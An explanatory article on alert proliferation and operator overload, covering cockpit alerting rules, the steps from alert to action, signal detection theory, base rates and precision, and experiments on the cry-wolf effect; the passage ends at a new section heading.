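# Alert proliferation and operator overload in automated monitoring systems

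## From detector to action: the steps an alert must pass through

Alert proliferation is the growth in the number of signals that automated monitoring systems send to the people who run aircraft, power plants, hospital wards and computer networks. Operator overload occurs when those people can no longer notice, understand and act on the few signals that matter. The problem appeared early in commercial aviation. In *Some Human Factors Issues in the Development and Evaluation of Cockpit Alerting*, Randle, Larsen and Williams (1980) reported that the Boeing 707 had 188 warning and caution alerts and the later, larger 747 had 455. They wrote that devices airlines had installed to reduce hazards were becoming hazards themselves.

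Automated monitors that alert a person, who must then decide what to do, are now common well beyond aviation, and people have recently begun using them to supervise AI systems. Aviation is still a good source of vocabulary because its regulators and researchers have described in detail what an alert is for and how it can fail.

### The parts of an alerting system

An alert is a signal that an automated system sends to draw a person's attention to something. It starts with a detector, which is either a sensor or a model that combines many measurements into one estimate of whether something is wrong. In an airliner, for example, a sensor measures the cabin's air pressure throughout the flight. Pilots express this pressure as cabin altitude, the height at which the outside air would be equally thin. A threshold determines how much evidence the detector needs before it issues an alert, in this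 case a cabin altitude above a set limit. The system then alerts the operator with a horn, a light, a message or some combination of these, and the operator has to respond.

*Flightcrew Alerting* (2010), guidance for aircraft manufacturers from the US Federal Aviation Administration, lists the parts of a complete alert function: the sensor, the condition that triggers the alert, the processing that assigns urgency and priority, and the form of presentation. Much of the difficulty arises after the alert is displayed, a stage the list does not cover.

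Detectors make two kinds of error. A false alert reports an event that did not occur, and a missed event is one for which the detector issues no alert. The detector's threshold determines the balance between the two. Randle and colleagues use "missed alert" to mean a valid alert that the crew does not perceive. A better sensor reduces missed events but does not reduce missed alerts.

The FAA defines a false alert as an incorrect alert caused by a failure of the alerting system or its sensor. This is narrower than the usual definition in detection research, which counts any alert that occurs without the event it is meant to signal, whatever the cause.

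A false alert can do direct harm. Randle and colleagues describe an airliner whose stall warning came on falsely just before liftoff. Because the warning was steady, the pilot was convinced that it was real and that the aircraft would not fly. The pilot tried to stop, but the aircraft overran the runway, hit several approach-light supports and caught fire. Investigators later examined the parts of the stall-warning system and found no evidence of a malfunction.

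A nuisance alert is technically correct but calls for no action. Airliners of the 1970s sounded a tone whenever they neared the altitude the crew had selected, including during normal climbs and descents. In a report, one pilot estimated that each pilot heard about 360 of these tones a month. The pilot added that someone who made one real altitude error in six months would by then have heard the tone some 2,000 times and learned to ignore it. In 1977 the FAA let operators switch off the tone for aircraft approaching their selected altitude, provided it still sounded when they departed from that altitude.

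The cause of an unnecessary alert makes little difference to the person who hears it. Randle and colleagues observed that alerts caused by a broken sensor, a routine deviation or an oversensitive threshold all reduce the system's credibility. According to the FAA guidance, frequent false or nuisance alerts also increase workload and may lead a crew to ignore a real alert.

### Warning, caution and advisory

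The FAA's rule on cockpit alerts, *14 CFR 25.1322 amendment 131* (2022), classifies them by how soon the crew must be aware of them and respond. A warning requires immediate awareness and an immediate response. A caution also requires immediate awareness, but the response can come later. An advisory requires awareness and may require a later response. Warnings are red, cautions are amber or yellow, and advisories may be any colour except red or green. Warnings and cautions must reach the crew through at least two senses, typically sight and hearing.

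The FAA guidance classes some warnings, such as those about nearby terrain, as time-critical. These have their own voice or tone because the crew has no time to look up what a general warning light refers to.

An alert's level shows how urgent it is, not how likely it is to be true, so a false warning appears in the same red as a real one. The rule separately requires designers to minimise the effects of false alerts. It also requires a means of suppressing the sound or flashing of a malfunctioning alert, but crews must not be able to operate it "by habitual reflexive action". The drafters evidently expected pilots to silence alerts without thinking.

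### Five steps between the alert and the result

Even a well-timed alert improves safety only if the operator acts on it. In *Analysis of alerting system failures in commercial aviation accidents*, written at NASA in 2017, Randall Mumaw divides this response into five steps. The operator has to detect the alert, understand it, select an action, prioritize that action against other tasks, and execute it.

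For decades, the cabin-altitude alert on the Boeing 737 was only a horn, which crews had to tell apart from the alert for an aircraft wrongly set up for take-off. Suppose the cabin fails to pressurise during the climb and the horn sounds. Pilots absorbed in another problem may not notice it, and the sequence ends there. If they do hear it, they have to understand it. A pilot who mistakes it for the take-off alert may start checking the flaps while the cabin air gets thinner.

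Once the pilots realise that the cabin lacks pressure, they can select an action: put on oxygen masks, work through the pressurisation procedure, and descend if that fails. The masks take priority over the radio, diagnosis and any other active alert, because pilots who are short of oxygen soon lose the ability to do anything else. To execute the action, the pilots must fit the masks properly, get the aircraft descending, and see some indication in the cockpit that the cabin altitude is coming down. The 737 received a separate light for this alert only in 2011, six years after the accident that prompted the change.

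Mumaw criticises certification for concentrating on the beginning of this chain. In his experience, evaluations of new cockpits rely mostly on the opinions of pilots and other experts, include few experiments, and give a lot of credit for the mere presence of an alert. The later steps receive little formal study, although in 42 of the 46 events he had analysed, alerting was absent or broke down at one of these later steps. He looked only at accidents and serious incidents, so that figure shows how alerting fails but not how often. He says that data on alerts that crews handled well are scarce.

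The steps also multiply. If a crew gets through each one 95 times in 100, having got through the one before, it completes all five only about 77 times in 100. (These are illustrative figures, not measurements.)

Mumaw, Haworth and Feary (2019), in *The Role of Alerting System Failures in Loss of Control Accidents*, include no separate step for judging whether an alert is true. They place disbelief at the very end of their sequence, so a crew that takes an alert for a nuisance and decides not to act counts as having failed at execution. Randle and colleagues put a validity check directly after perception, which seems more natural because the doubt arises before any thought about what to do. The check also takes time, and they point out that a crew has hardly any when a stall warning occurs during take-off.

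The steps are harder to tell apart after an event than they are in the scheme. Mumaw and colleagues classed an alert as undetected when it had been on for more than five seconds and the pilots had neither taken any suitable action nor mentioned the hazard. A crew that heard the alert and silently dismissed it would be classed the same way. Randle and colleagues had met this problem decades earlier. In their diagram of what can happen to a single alert, an alert that nobody perceives and one that somebody ignores lead to the same outcome, so an observer cannot tell which happened.

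### Situation awareness

An alert should restore what is usually called situation awareness. Mica Endsley's standard model divides it into three levels: perceiving what is happening, comprehending what it means, and projecting what comes next. *Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing* (2023) illustrates the model with an air traffic controller who has to prevent collisions. The controller perceives the aircraft in the airspace, comprehends that two of them are on converging courses, and projects that they will come too close. The controller then uses this understanding to decide what to do and acts. The action changes the situation, which gives the controller something new to perceive.

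Endsley's levels, which describe what a person knows, can be matched approximately to Mumaw's steps, which describe what a person does about an alert. The failures below come from Mumaw and colleagues, but the matching is an inference from the definitions.

| Step | Ways it fails | Level of situation awareness it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Another signal masks the alert; attention is fixed elsewhere | Perception |
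| Understand | The alert resembles another one; the message does not name the hazard | Comprehension, and projection to judge the urgency |
| Select an action | The crew never trained for it; nothing links the alert to a checklist | Comprehension |
| Set priorities | The crew is busy with a less important hazard | Projection |
| Execute | The response is late, weak or incomplete | Perception again, to see whether the action is working |

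The match is loose, partly because designers sometimes build an alert so that the person can skip a level. A cockpit voice alert that calls "pull up" includes the action to take, so the pilot can pull up first and work out where the terrain is afterward.

The levels are most useful for matching repairs to failures. *Situation awareness errors in anesthesia and critical care in 200 cases* reproduces Endsley's list of errors. Data that are hard to detect belong to perception, a wrong mental model (a mistaken idea of how the situation works) to comprehension, and carrying a current trend too far forward to projection. The pilot who checks the flaps while the cabin lacks pressure has heard the horn but is applying the wrong mental model, so a louder horn would not help.

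### Three burdens under one name

People who complain of alert overload may mean any of three things. The most familiar is the number of alerts over a shift or a month. The altitude tone was a burden of this kind. At 360 a month, or about twelve a day, it took up little time, but repetition made it one of the normal sounds of flying, and it lost its value as an alert.

Operators face a different burden when many demands arrive at once. Engineers in process plants call the extreme case an alarm flood, in which alerts come faster than the operator can handle them. According to Randle and colleagues, each alert in a flood still follows the same logic as an alert on its own, but which ones the crew postpones, and for how long, matters much more. Even one alert can be too many if it comes at a bad time. They quote a captain who was landing with the flaps stuck when the aircraft began to sink too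 fast and set off the ground-proximity voice warning. The warning was so loud that it blocked all talk in the cockpit and with the tower, including the callouts of speed and height that the crew needed to land.

An operator can also fail to respond correctly to a single alert on a quiet day if the alert is hard to interpret. The 737 horn is one example. Another is the clucking sound on the DC-10, which could mean that the aircraft was flying too fast or that the slats (movable surfaces on the front edge of the wing) were extended. The ground-proximity voice gave the same "pull up" warning for four different conditions, without indicating which one applied. Coded sounds save equipment when there are few of them, but Randle and colleagues concluded that modern cockpits had so many that pilots could not reliably remember their meanings, especially under stress.

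A remedy for one of these burdens can leave the others untouched. Silencing the altitude tone spared pilots hundreds of sounds a month but did not help a crew facing a dozen messages after an engine failure. The FAA guidance recommends an umbrella message for that case, with a single "engine shutdown" replacing separate messages about the generator, hydraulic pump and air supply that stopped with the engine. This shortens the burst but hardly changes the monthly total, because engines seldom fail. The light on the 737 made one alert easier to understand but did not reduce the number of alerts.

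Some remedies reduce one part of the operator's work but add to another. The FAA's guidance describes a single "doors" message that replaces several messages about individual open doors. The crew has less to read but must then find out which doors are open. So a claim that a system has halved the number of alerts per day is, by itself, evidence only about the daily total.

### When detecting more means catching less

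Improving the detector can make the overall result worse, because the result also depends on the person. Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, modelled the automated monitor and the human operator as two imperfect detectors that observe partly the same noisy information. Designers normally set the threshold that gives the monitor alone its best combination of detections and false alerts. In the model, this threshold was not the best one for the monitor and person together, and Sorkin and Woods expected large gains from choosing it with the operator's workload in mind. Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, summarise the result by saying that the person and monitor together may do better than the person alone only if the monitor's rate of false alerts is relatively low.

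A monitor that detects more events can cause the whole system, including the operator, to catch fewer. Let *h* be the share of real events for which the detector issues an alert, and *r* the share of those alerts that the operator carries through all five steps. The system then catches *h* × *r* of the events through alerts. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that *h* is 80 per cent and *r* is 90 per cent, so the system catches 72 per cent. A more sensitive detector raises *h* to 95 per cent but issues many more alerts. If the extra alerts wear the operator down until *r* drops below about 76 per cent, the system catches fewer real events, even though the detector tested alone would show a higher hit rate. This calculation leaves out events that people notice without an alert, and the number of those can also fall once people come to rely on the monitor.

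## Why a more sensitive detector produces mostly false alerts

A detector that catches more real events usually issues more false alerts too. Signal detection theory, which dates from the 1940s, explains why. It applies to any person or device that has to decide from uncertain evidence whether something is there.

### Two overlapping distributions

A hypothetical company uses a monitor to check log-ins to its network for stolen passwords. The monitor combines the time, place and device of each log-in into a single score, with higher scores meaning stronger evidence of theft. An employee travelling with a new laptop scores higher than one at a desk, and a careful thief may score lower than the traveller. On a graph of how often each score occurs, ordinary log-ins form one bell-shaped curve, and thefts form a second that is further to the right but overlaps the first.

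The distance between their peaks, measured in standard deviations (the usual unit of a curve's spread), is called d′, or "d-prime". It measures the detector's discrimination, which is how well the score separates thefts from ordinary log-ins. If d′ is 0, the curves coincide and the score is useless. The monitor issues an alert for every log-in that scores above a threshold. The hit rate is the share of thefts above the threshold, and the false-alert rate is the share of ordinary log-ins above it.

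Suppose d′ is 3, so the average theft scores 3 standard deviations above the average ordinary log-in. If the designer sets the threshold 2.33 standard deviations above the average ordinary log-in, 1 per cent of ordinary log-ins exceed it. The threshold is then 0.67 standard deviations below the average theft, so 75 per cent of thefts exceed it.

A tester can also work backwards from the two rates to d′. Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, give the formula:

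d′ = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alert rate)

Here *z*(*p*) is the point on a standard normal curve with a share *p* of the area to its left. In the example, d′ = 0.67 − (−2.33) = 3. The formula assumes that both curves are normal and equally wide. If they are not, a d′ measured at one threshold may poorly predict the rates at another, especially in the far tails, where a detector of rare events often has to work.

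### Two ways to catch more

A company that wants to catch more than 75 per cent of thefts can lower the threshold. If it accepts alerts on 10 per cent of ordinary log-ins, the same monitor catches 96 per cent of thefts. Or it can improve the detector, perhaps by adding a new source of evidence, so that the curves move apart. With a d′ of 4, the monitor catches 95 per cent of thefts and still alerts on only 1 per cent of ordinary log-ins.

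People describe both changes as making the detector "more sensitive". In detection research, sensitivity means d′, which does not depend on the threshold. In medicine, a test's sensitivity is its hit rate, which either change can raise. Swets, Dawes and Monahan, in *Better Decisions through Science*, likewise distinguish methods that make a diagnosis more accurate from methods that balance the true cases found against the false positives.

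A higher hit rate alone does not show whether a detector has become better at telling signals from noise or just readier to raise an alert. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, make the same point about people who watch for rare signals and detect fewer over time. Their hits fall in either case, but their false alerts rise if their discrimination has declined and fall if they have only become more cautious. Researchers who record only hits cannot tell which has happened, and neither can a buyer whose supplier reports that a new version "detects 20 per cent more".

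### Precision and the base rate

A person who receives an alert wants to know how likely it is to be real. The hit rate and false-alert rate cannot answer this without the base rate, the share of all monitored events that are real. If *b* is the base rate, *h* the hit rate and *f* the false-alert rate, then

precision = *b* × *h* / (*b* × *h* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

The share of alerts that are real is the number of true alerts divided by the number of all alerts. Suppose a company has a million log-ins, of which 100 are thefts. At a false-alert rate of 1 per cent, the monitor catches 75 of the thefts but also issues alerts on about 10,000 of the 999,900 ordinary log-ins, so fewer than 1 per cent of its alerts are real.

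| d′ | False-alert rate | Thefts caught, of 100 | False alerts | Alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1% | 75 | 10,000 | 1 in 130 |
| 3 | 6.7% | 93 | 67,000 | 1 in 720 |
| 3 | 10% | 96 | 100,000 | 1 in 1,050 |
| 4 | 1% | 95 | 10,000 | 1 in 110 |

The better detector in the last row catches 20 more thefts without adding false alerts, but more than 99 per cent of its alerts are still false. The monitor would need a d′ of about 4.5 to still catch 75 thefts and have half its alerts be real.

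These alerts carry information. A log-in picked at random has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being a theft, and one that triggers an alert at the strictest threshold is about 75 times as likely to be a theft. Thefts are so rare that this is still a chance of less than 1 per cent.

A detector's developers and operators can therefore judge it very differently. *The Threat Detection System That Cried Wolf* (Cazares, 2017) illustrates this with an imaginary scanner for air cargo. Of 10,100 items, 100 contain explosives. The scanner issues alerts on 90 of those and on 500 of the 10,000 harmless items. The hit rate of 90 per cent and false-alert rate of 5 per cent look good to the developer, but about 85 per cent of the alerts the operator receives are false. By the formula above, the scanner's d′ is about 2.9, close to that of the log-in monitor. Its precision is about 20 times higher than the monitor's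 because 1 item in 100 is dangerous, compared with 1 in 10,000 for the monitor.

When real events are common, even a weaker detector can produce mostly correct alerts. The experiment in *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* used an alerting system with a sensitivity (d′) of 2.6 to find faulty products. Half of the products were faulty, and 90 per cent of the alerts were correct. If the hit rate and false-alert rate stayed the same but faults were as rare as the company's real events, about one alert in 1,100 would be correct.

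Outside the laboratory, the events that detectors look for are usually rare. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) puts the base rate well below 1 per cent in cancer screening and airport baggage checks. Collisions are also rare for any one driver, and *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* concludes that only a small proportion of collision alerts will be real, even from systems with high hit rates and low false-alert rates.

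Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, imagined a small installation whose computers write a million log records a day. It suffers two intrusions a day, each affecting about ten records, so about 20 of the million records are evidence of an intrusion. Even a detector that recognised all 20 would need a false-alert rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alerts to be real. If it recognised a more realistic 70 per cent of them, with the same false-alert rate, 58 per cent of its alerts would still be real. The false-alert rate matters far more than the hit rate because it applies to almost all the records.

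Axelsson compared this requirement with published tests of detectors. Several had false-alert rates 10 to 1,000 times too high, though some detectors that looked for the signatures of known attacks came close to meeting it. Those tests are more than 25 years old, and his base rate was an assumption. His argument that the base rate falls over time is less dated. Faster computers write more records, and the number of intrusions is unlikely to grow as quickly. An organisation that monitors more of its harmless activity can therefore lose precision even if its detector doesn't change.

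"False alarm rate" has at least three meanings, so figures for false alerts are easy to misread. Axelsson uses it for the share of harmless events that set off an alert, which is 1 per cent for the company's strictest threshold. Meteorologists sometimes use it for the share of alerts that are false, which is over 99 per cent for the same monitor. Cazares uses it for the number of false alerts per unit of time, area or distance, a measure needed when harmless events cannot be counted, as when a mine detector sweeps continuous ground.

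### The price of an extra catch

If the company moves its threshold so that the false-alert rate rises from 1 per cent to 10 per cent, it catches about 21 more thefts and gets about 90,000 more false alerts, or about 4,300 for each extra theft caught.

Frequent false alerts can still be worth accepting. *The “Clinician’s illusion” and the epidemiology, diagnosis and treatment of depressive disorders* recounts an example that Nesse and colleagues used to explain panic attacks. An impala hears a sound behind a bush, too loud for a mouse but not loud enough to be sure it's a lion. Fleeing from nothing wastes some energy and interrupts its feeding, but if it ignores a lion, it may die. Nesse and colleagues call this the smoke detector principle, which holds that a good detector will issue many false alerts when a miss does far more harm than a false alert.

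Signal detection theory gives the best threshold for any ratio of costs. Let β be the height of the theft curve at the threshold divided by the height of the ordinary curve. Meyer and Kuchar give the optimum, which in simplified form is

β = ((1 − *b*) / *b*) × (cost of a false alert / cost of a miss)

The harm of each error is how much worse its outcome is than that of the right decision in the same situation. The best threshold is then (ln β) / d′ standard deviations above the midpoint between the two peaks. It is higher when events are rarer and lower when misses are more harmful.

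Suppose the company estimates that a missed theft costs 10,000 times as much as a false alert. The first factor is 9,999 and the second is 1/10,000, so β is almost exactly 1. The logarithm of 1 is 0, which puts the threshold at the midpoint, 1.5 standard deviations above the average ordinary log-in. The monitor then catches 93 thefts and issues about 67,000 false alerts. With the cost of one false alert as the unit, misses and false alerts together cost about 134,000, compared with about 260,000 at the strict threshold and 143,000 at the loosest.

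The best threshold is the point at which catching one more theft is worth exactly as much as the extra false alerts cost. Around the strict threshold, catching one more theft adds about 840 false alerts. That number rises to 10,000 at the midpoint and about 19,000 at the loosest threshold. The figure of 4,300 is the average over the whole move from strict to loosest. At the midpoint, a log-in that only just sets off an alert is no more likely to be a theft than a log-in picked at random. Given the costs, the designer is still right to issue that alert, provided that someone will act on the true ones.

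### Counting the operator's response

The cost formula treats a theft as caught once the monitor issues an alert. With the operator included, the share caught is again *h* × *r*, where *r* is the operator's chance of acting on a true alert. If 1 marks the strict threshold and 2 the loose one, the loose threshold catches fewer thefts when *h*₂ × *r*₂ is less than *h*₁ × *r*₁, which means

*r*₂ / *r*₁ < *h*₁ / *h*₂ = 0.75 / 0.957 = 0.78

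The company therefore loses by lowering its threshold if ten times as many false alerts make the operator more than about 22 per cent less likely to act on a true one.

When a monitor already detects most events, even a small drop in the operator's response rate can cancel the benefit of a lower threshold. If the lower threshold raises detection from 95 to 99 per cent of events, a fall of just over 4 per cent in the response rate cancels the gain.

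These figures compare only thefts caught. If the harm from false alerts is also counted, a smaller drop in the operator's response is enough to remove the advantage of the designer's optimum. Suppose the operator acts on every true alert at the strict threshold, and each false alert does the same harm whether or not anyone responds to it. The midpoint threshold then does more harm overall than the strict one once the operator's response drops by about 14 per cent.

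A shortage of time can cause a much larger drop, even if the operator keeps trusting the monitor. Suppose the company's staff can examine about 10,000 alerts, roughly as many as the strict threshold produces. At that threshold they examine every alert and find 75 thefts. At the loosest threshold they can examine only a tenth of the alerts, and if they choose at random, they find about 10 thefts. They could still find the original 75 by examining the highest-scoring alerts first, but only if the alerts show their scores.

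Operators may also stop believing alerts. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* (Roulston and Smith, 2004) added this effect to a standard model of weather warnings. Under the standard model, a forecaster should issue a warning whenever the probability of the event exceeds the cost of precautions divided by the loss they would prevent. Roulston and Smith used Aesop's shepherd boy as an example, pricing an hour's work by six villagers at $60 and three sheep at $600. By this rule, the boy should have cried "wolf" whenever he thought a wolf at least 10 per cent likely, and up to 90 per cent of his cries could have been false.

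Roulston and Smith then assumed that people comply less as the forecaster lowers the warning threshold. In one case, precautions cost a hundredth of the loss, users were fairly tolerant of false warnings, and forecasts of every probability were about equally common. The standard model puts the threshold at 1 per cent, but accounting for compliance raised the best threshold to about 30 per cent, which reduced the expected cost by more than half. Under their formula, compliance would be about 40 per cent at the original threshold and 79 per cent at the new one. The formula is an assumption, and they acknowledge that the real relation between thresholds and compliance is poorly understood.

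They also found that a higher threshold helps little when events are rare and users are very intolerant of false warnings. It then cut expected costs by less than 5 per cent, because forecasts with a high enough probability to persuade such users hardly ever occur. Similarly, if the company's staff acted only on alerts that were at least 60 per cent likely to be real, the monitor would have to withhold all the others. It would issue about one false alert in a million log-ins and catch about four of the 100 thefts. The monitor could catch most thefts with alerts that those staff would believe only if it became better at distinguishing thefts from legitimate log-ins.

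### Adding detectors

Organisations often respond to a missed event by installing another detector. Suppose an airliner has 20 independent detectors for 20 different faults, and each issues a false alert on 1 per cent of flights. The chance that a flight has no false alerts is 0.99 to the power of 20, or 82 per cent, so 18 per cent of flights have at least one. For only 1 per cent of flights to have a false alert, each detector would have to issue one no more than about once in 2,000 flights. With 455 independent detectors, one for each of the 747's alerts, the limit would be about once in 45,000 flights.

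In practice, alerts are correlated because detectors share sensors, power supplies and surroundings. The average is still 20 false alerts per 100 flights, but they fall on fewer flights. In the extreme case, a single shared fault sets off all 20 detectors together. Ninety-nine flights in 100 then have no false alerts, and the crew of the remaining one faces an alarm flood of 20.

True alerts arrive in groups as well. Axelsson estimated that each intrusion affects ten records, so a detector that checks each record could issue ten alerts for one intruder. *Setting the threshold for high throughput detectors* (2017) describes a test with nearly 2,500 anomaly detectors (which look for unusual activity) running at once. The flow of data nearly doubled during attacks, so detectors with fixed thresholds would tend to issue more alerts just when analysts were busiest. The researchers recalculated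 the threshold every minute to hold the alert rate down. The detectors then averaged 0.43 alerts a minute, or about 620 a day, and spread them more evenly. The drawback is that such a rule has to require stronger evidence for each alert when the data flow rises, which in this test happened during attacks.

Adding a second monitor for the same event can work better than lowering the first one's threshold. If the company adds another monitor as good as the first, with independent errors, and investigates whenever either issues an alert, it catches 94 thefts and receives about 20,000 false alerts. Lowering the first monitor's threshold enough to catch 93 thefts produces 67,000 false alerts. But if both monitors make the same mistakes, perhaps because they read the same data, the second catches no additional thefts.

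The operator can also act as a second detector by examining the evidence before deciding. Meyer and Kuchar calculated the best performance the operator and the alerting system can achieve together. If each has a d′ of 1, the combination can reach about 1.3. If the operator has a d′ of 1 and the system a d′ of 2, the combination can reach only 2.06, barely more than the system alone. These figures are probably too high, because they assume that the operator and the system have independent information, but in practice both often see the same data.

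To get the full benefit of the system, an operator must require less evidence of a problem after an alert and more when there is none. The size of this adjustment depends on how good the system is. Relying too much on a poor system can leave the operator doing worse than with no system, while an operator who gives too little weight to a very good one can do worse than the system would alone.

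## How people respond when most alerts are false

So far *r*, the operator's chance of acting on a true alert, has been an invented number. Psychologists have measured how people respond to unreliable monitors, mostly by giving volunteers one to use alongside other work. The results depend a good deal on how often the monitor is wrong and on what else the volunteer can look at.

### Compliance and reliance

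The standard vocabulary comes from Joachim Meyer's *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (2004), which separates two ways of depending on a warning system. Compliance means acting when the system issues an alert, and reliance means assuming that all is well when it does not. A pilot with an icing monitor complies by switching on the heating when an alert appears, and relies on the monitor by not checking for ice otherwise. An earlier experiment, *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001), had suggested that these might be two dimensions of trust. It also found that people did not make the best use of the warnings, whether or not the warnings were valid.

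A person can have high compliance and low reliance, or the reverse. Compliance should depend on precision, and reliance on how often nothing is wrong when the monitor gives no alert. These two rates are very different for a detector of rare events. At its strict threshold, the hypothetical log-in monitor issues about 130 alerts for every theft it catches, but only about 1 in 40,000 of the log-ins it doesn't flag is a theft. A sensible employee would therefore have low compliance and high reliance.

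In theory, false alerts reduce compliance, so people respond to alerts late or not at all, while misses reduce reliance, so people start checking the raw data themselves and do worse at their other tasks. A lower alert threshold causes more false alerts and fewer misses, so it should make people comply less and rely more.

Strong reliance on a monitor also carries a risk, which researchers call complacency. *Integrating Imperfect Automated Aids Into Multi-Task Situations* (Colcombe, 2006) reviews experiments in which the monitor's first miss did the most harm. The monitor had caught every earlier event, so the operator had stopped checking the underlying data and missed this one too.

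### The cry-wolf effect and probability matching

When many alerts are false, people become less likely to act on them, which is known as the cry-wolf effect. *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger* (Getty, Swets and colleagues, 1995) measured how fast people responded as the share of real alerts varied. According to a later summary in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014), most responses in that study were quick when at least 39 per cent of the alerts were real, and slow when only 25 per cent were.

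When most alerts are false, people may respond more slowly or, more seriously, leave some alerts unanswered. *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability* (Bliss, Gilson and Deaton, 1995) describes an experiment in which 25, 50 or 75 per cent of alerts were real. About 90 per cent of participants responded to roughly the share of alerts they expected to be real. The other 10 per cent responded to all the alerts or to none.

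Most people act on about the same proportion of alerts as are real, a strategy psychologists call probability matching. It is a poor strategy when people cannot tell real alerts from false ones. Suppose a quarter of the alerts are real and someone acts on a random quarter of them. That person makes the right decision about 62 per cent of the time and catches a quarter of the real events. Ignoring every alert would be right 75 per cent of the time, and acting on every alert would catch all the real events.

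The same holds whatever the errors cost. Let *p* be the precision, *s* the share of alerts the person acts on, *M* the harm of ignoring a real alert and *F* the harm of acting on a false one. The expected harm per alert is

*p* × (1 − *s*) × *M* + (1 − *p*) × *s* × *F*

The harm changes linearly with *s*, so it is lowest when the person acts on either every alert or none. Acting on every alert is better if *p* × *M* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *F*, and otherwise acting on none is. With a precision of 25 per cent, the person does better to act on every alert if a miss is more than three times as harmful as an unnecessary response. Acting on some alerts and ignoring others makes sense only if the person has a reason to pick those ones.

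Manzey and colleagues repeated the test over a wider range of precision and got a less clear result. Fifty-six students each played the operator of a simulated chemical plant. They ordered supplies, which took mental arithmetic, while a monitor inspected containers of the finished product at about six a minute. A red light meant that a container was faulty and should be reworked. In every condition, the monitor flagged 80 per cent of the faulty containers and 40 per cent of the good ones. The researchers changed only how common faults were, which moved precision from 10 to 90 per cent. Before the experiment, the participants practised with the monitor and then saw its true record.

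In the second half of the experiment, the group for whom 10 per cent of alerts were real responded to about 16 per cent of them. The groups for whom 70 and 90 per cent were real responded to nearly all of them. Many individuals did not respond in proportion to the share of real alerts, although averages like these suggest such probability matching. Of the 35 people for whom half or fewer of the alerts were real, 16 ignored more than nine alerts in ten, 16 responded to some and ignored others, and 3 responded to practically all. Even the 16 who responded to some mostly answered more alerts than matching would predict, for example 66 per cent when half were real.

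The cry-wolf effect appeared, but an average response rate is a poor predictor of what any one operator will do. If a company's staff respond to 30 per cent of alerts, each person may be answering about a third of them, or about one person in three may be answering every alert while the others have stopped responding. The company would need a different remedy in each case.

### Do false alerts or misses do more damage?

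Designers usually accept false alerts to avoid misses. Two experiments from one research group at the University of Illinois support opposite conclusions about whether this is wise.

Wickens and Colcombe had student pilots hold a cursor on a target with a joystick, as a stand-in for flying, while watching a small traffic display. A new aircraft appeared every ten seconds, and the pilots had to click on any that would pass within three miles. A monitor issued an alert when it predicted such a conflict, and it was wrong about a quarter of the time. For the first 12 pilots, the monitor had 10 misses and 10 false alerts among 80 aircraft. For another 12, the researchers lowered the alert threshold, which gave 4 misses and 16 false alerts.

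The second group did better at both tasks. Their tracking error was about 11 per cent lower, and they distinguished conflicts from safe passes far more accurately, with a d′ of 3.38 compared with 1.89. Wickens and Colcombe concluded that a low threshold is justified, because misses hurt the pilots' performance more than the extra false alerts did.

The cry-wolf effect in this experiment was small. Overall response times did not differ between the groups, and the pilots with more false alerts took about a second longer only when the tracking was easy or when the monitor used three levels of alert instead of two. With the ordinary two-level alert, a closer comparison of response times suggested that these pilots both complied and relied more, which the theory does not predict.

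Nor is it clear why they did so well. The monitors themselves were almost equally good at telling conflicts from safe passes, and Wickens and Colcombe admit that the large gain in accuracy is partly unexplained. They suggest that pilots who responded later saw the aircraft closer together, when the outcome was easier to judge. The better tracking, they think, came from pilots who trusted the silent monitor and kept their eyes on the main task. Colcombe's dissertation covers the same experiments and includes eye tracking, which should have shown this. It found no difference between the groups in where the pilots looked. (The abstract of the dissertation says that more false alerts made tracking worse, but its own results for the tracking task say the reverse.)

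*On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) reports the other experiment, which also combined tracking with monitoring, but the 32 students watched a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. They worked out its value from a bar and a moving needle, then judged whether it was still within a permitted range that changed every 30 seconds. The gauge went out of range on half the trials. One group had no help, one had a perfect monitor, and two had monitors that were wrong on 32 of 80 trials. One of these faulty monitors erred only by giving false alerts, so 56 per cent of its alerts were real. The other erred only by missing failures, and caught 8 of the 40.

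| Monitor | Average response time | Students' d′ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.82 s | 3.03 |
| Perfect | 0.42 s | 3.20 |
| Misses only | 0.88 s | 2.61 |
| False alerts only | 1.91 s | 2.04 |

The students whose monitor gave false alerts were slower and less accurate than those with no monitor. The students whose monitor missed four failures in five did not differ reliably from those with no monitor. When it did issue an alert, they responded as fast as the students with the perfect monitor, because they had learned that its alerts were always real.

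False alerts also reduced reliance, though by Meyer's account they should not affect it. The false-alert monitor never missed a failure, so the students could fully trust its silence, and the researchers had told them which kind of error to expect. Yet these students tracked worse than the perfect-monitor group even on trials when no alert sounded, apparently because they were still watching the gauge. Dixon and colleagues offer several possible reasons. The most natural is that false alerts are obvious and annoying, while misses can go unnoticed, so a person who keeps hearing false alerts may conclude that the monitor is generally unreliable.

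Researchers still disagree about whether this spill-over is typical. In Manzey and colleagues' chemical-plant experiment, every participant whose monitor was nearly always right when silent relied on it fully, no matter how many false alerts it issued.

The two Illinois experiments are easier to reconcile than their conclusions suggest. Wickens and Colcombe lowered the precision only from 78 to about 70 per cent, a mild test of people's tolerance for false alerts, while Dixon and colleagues compared 100 per cent with 56. Checking an alert was also much easier in the first experiment. Pilots could glance at the traffic display, which had a three-mile ring drawn around their own aircraft, and the picture became clearer if they waited a little. The students in the second experiment had to do sums, and they learned nothing new by waiting.

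Neither result is much evidence of how people respond to a monitor whose alerts are real 1 time in 100. Wickens and Colcombe warn against extending their advice to systems with a precision well below 50 per cent, where the cry-wolf effect may be much larger. They add that conflicts were far more common in their experiment than in any real airspace.

### When checking is cheap

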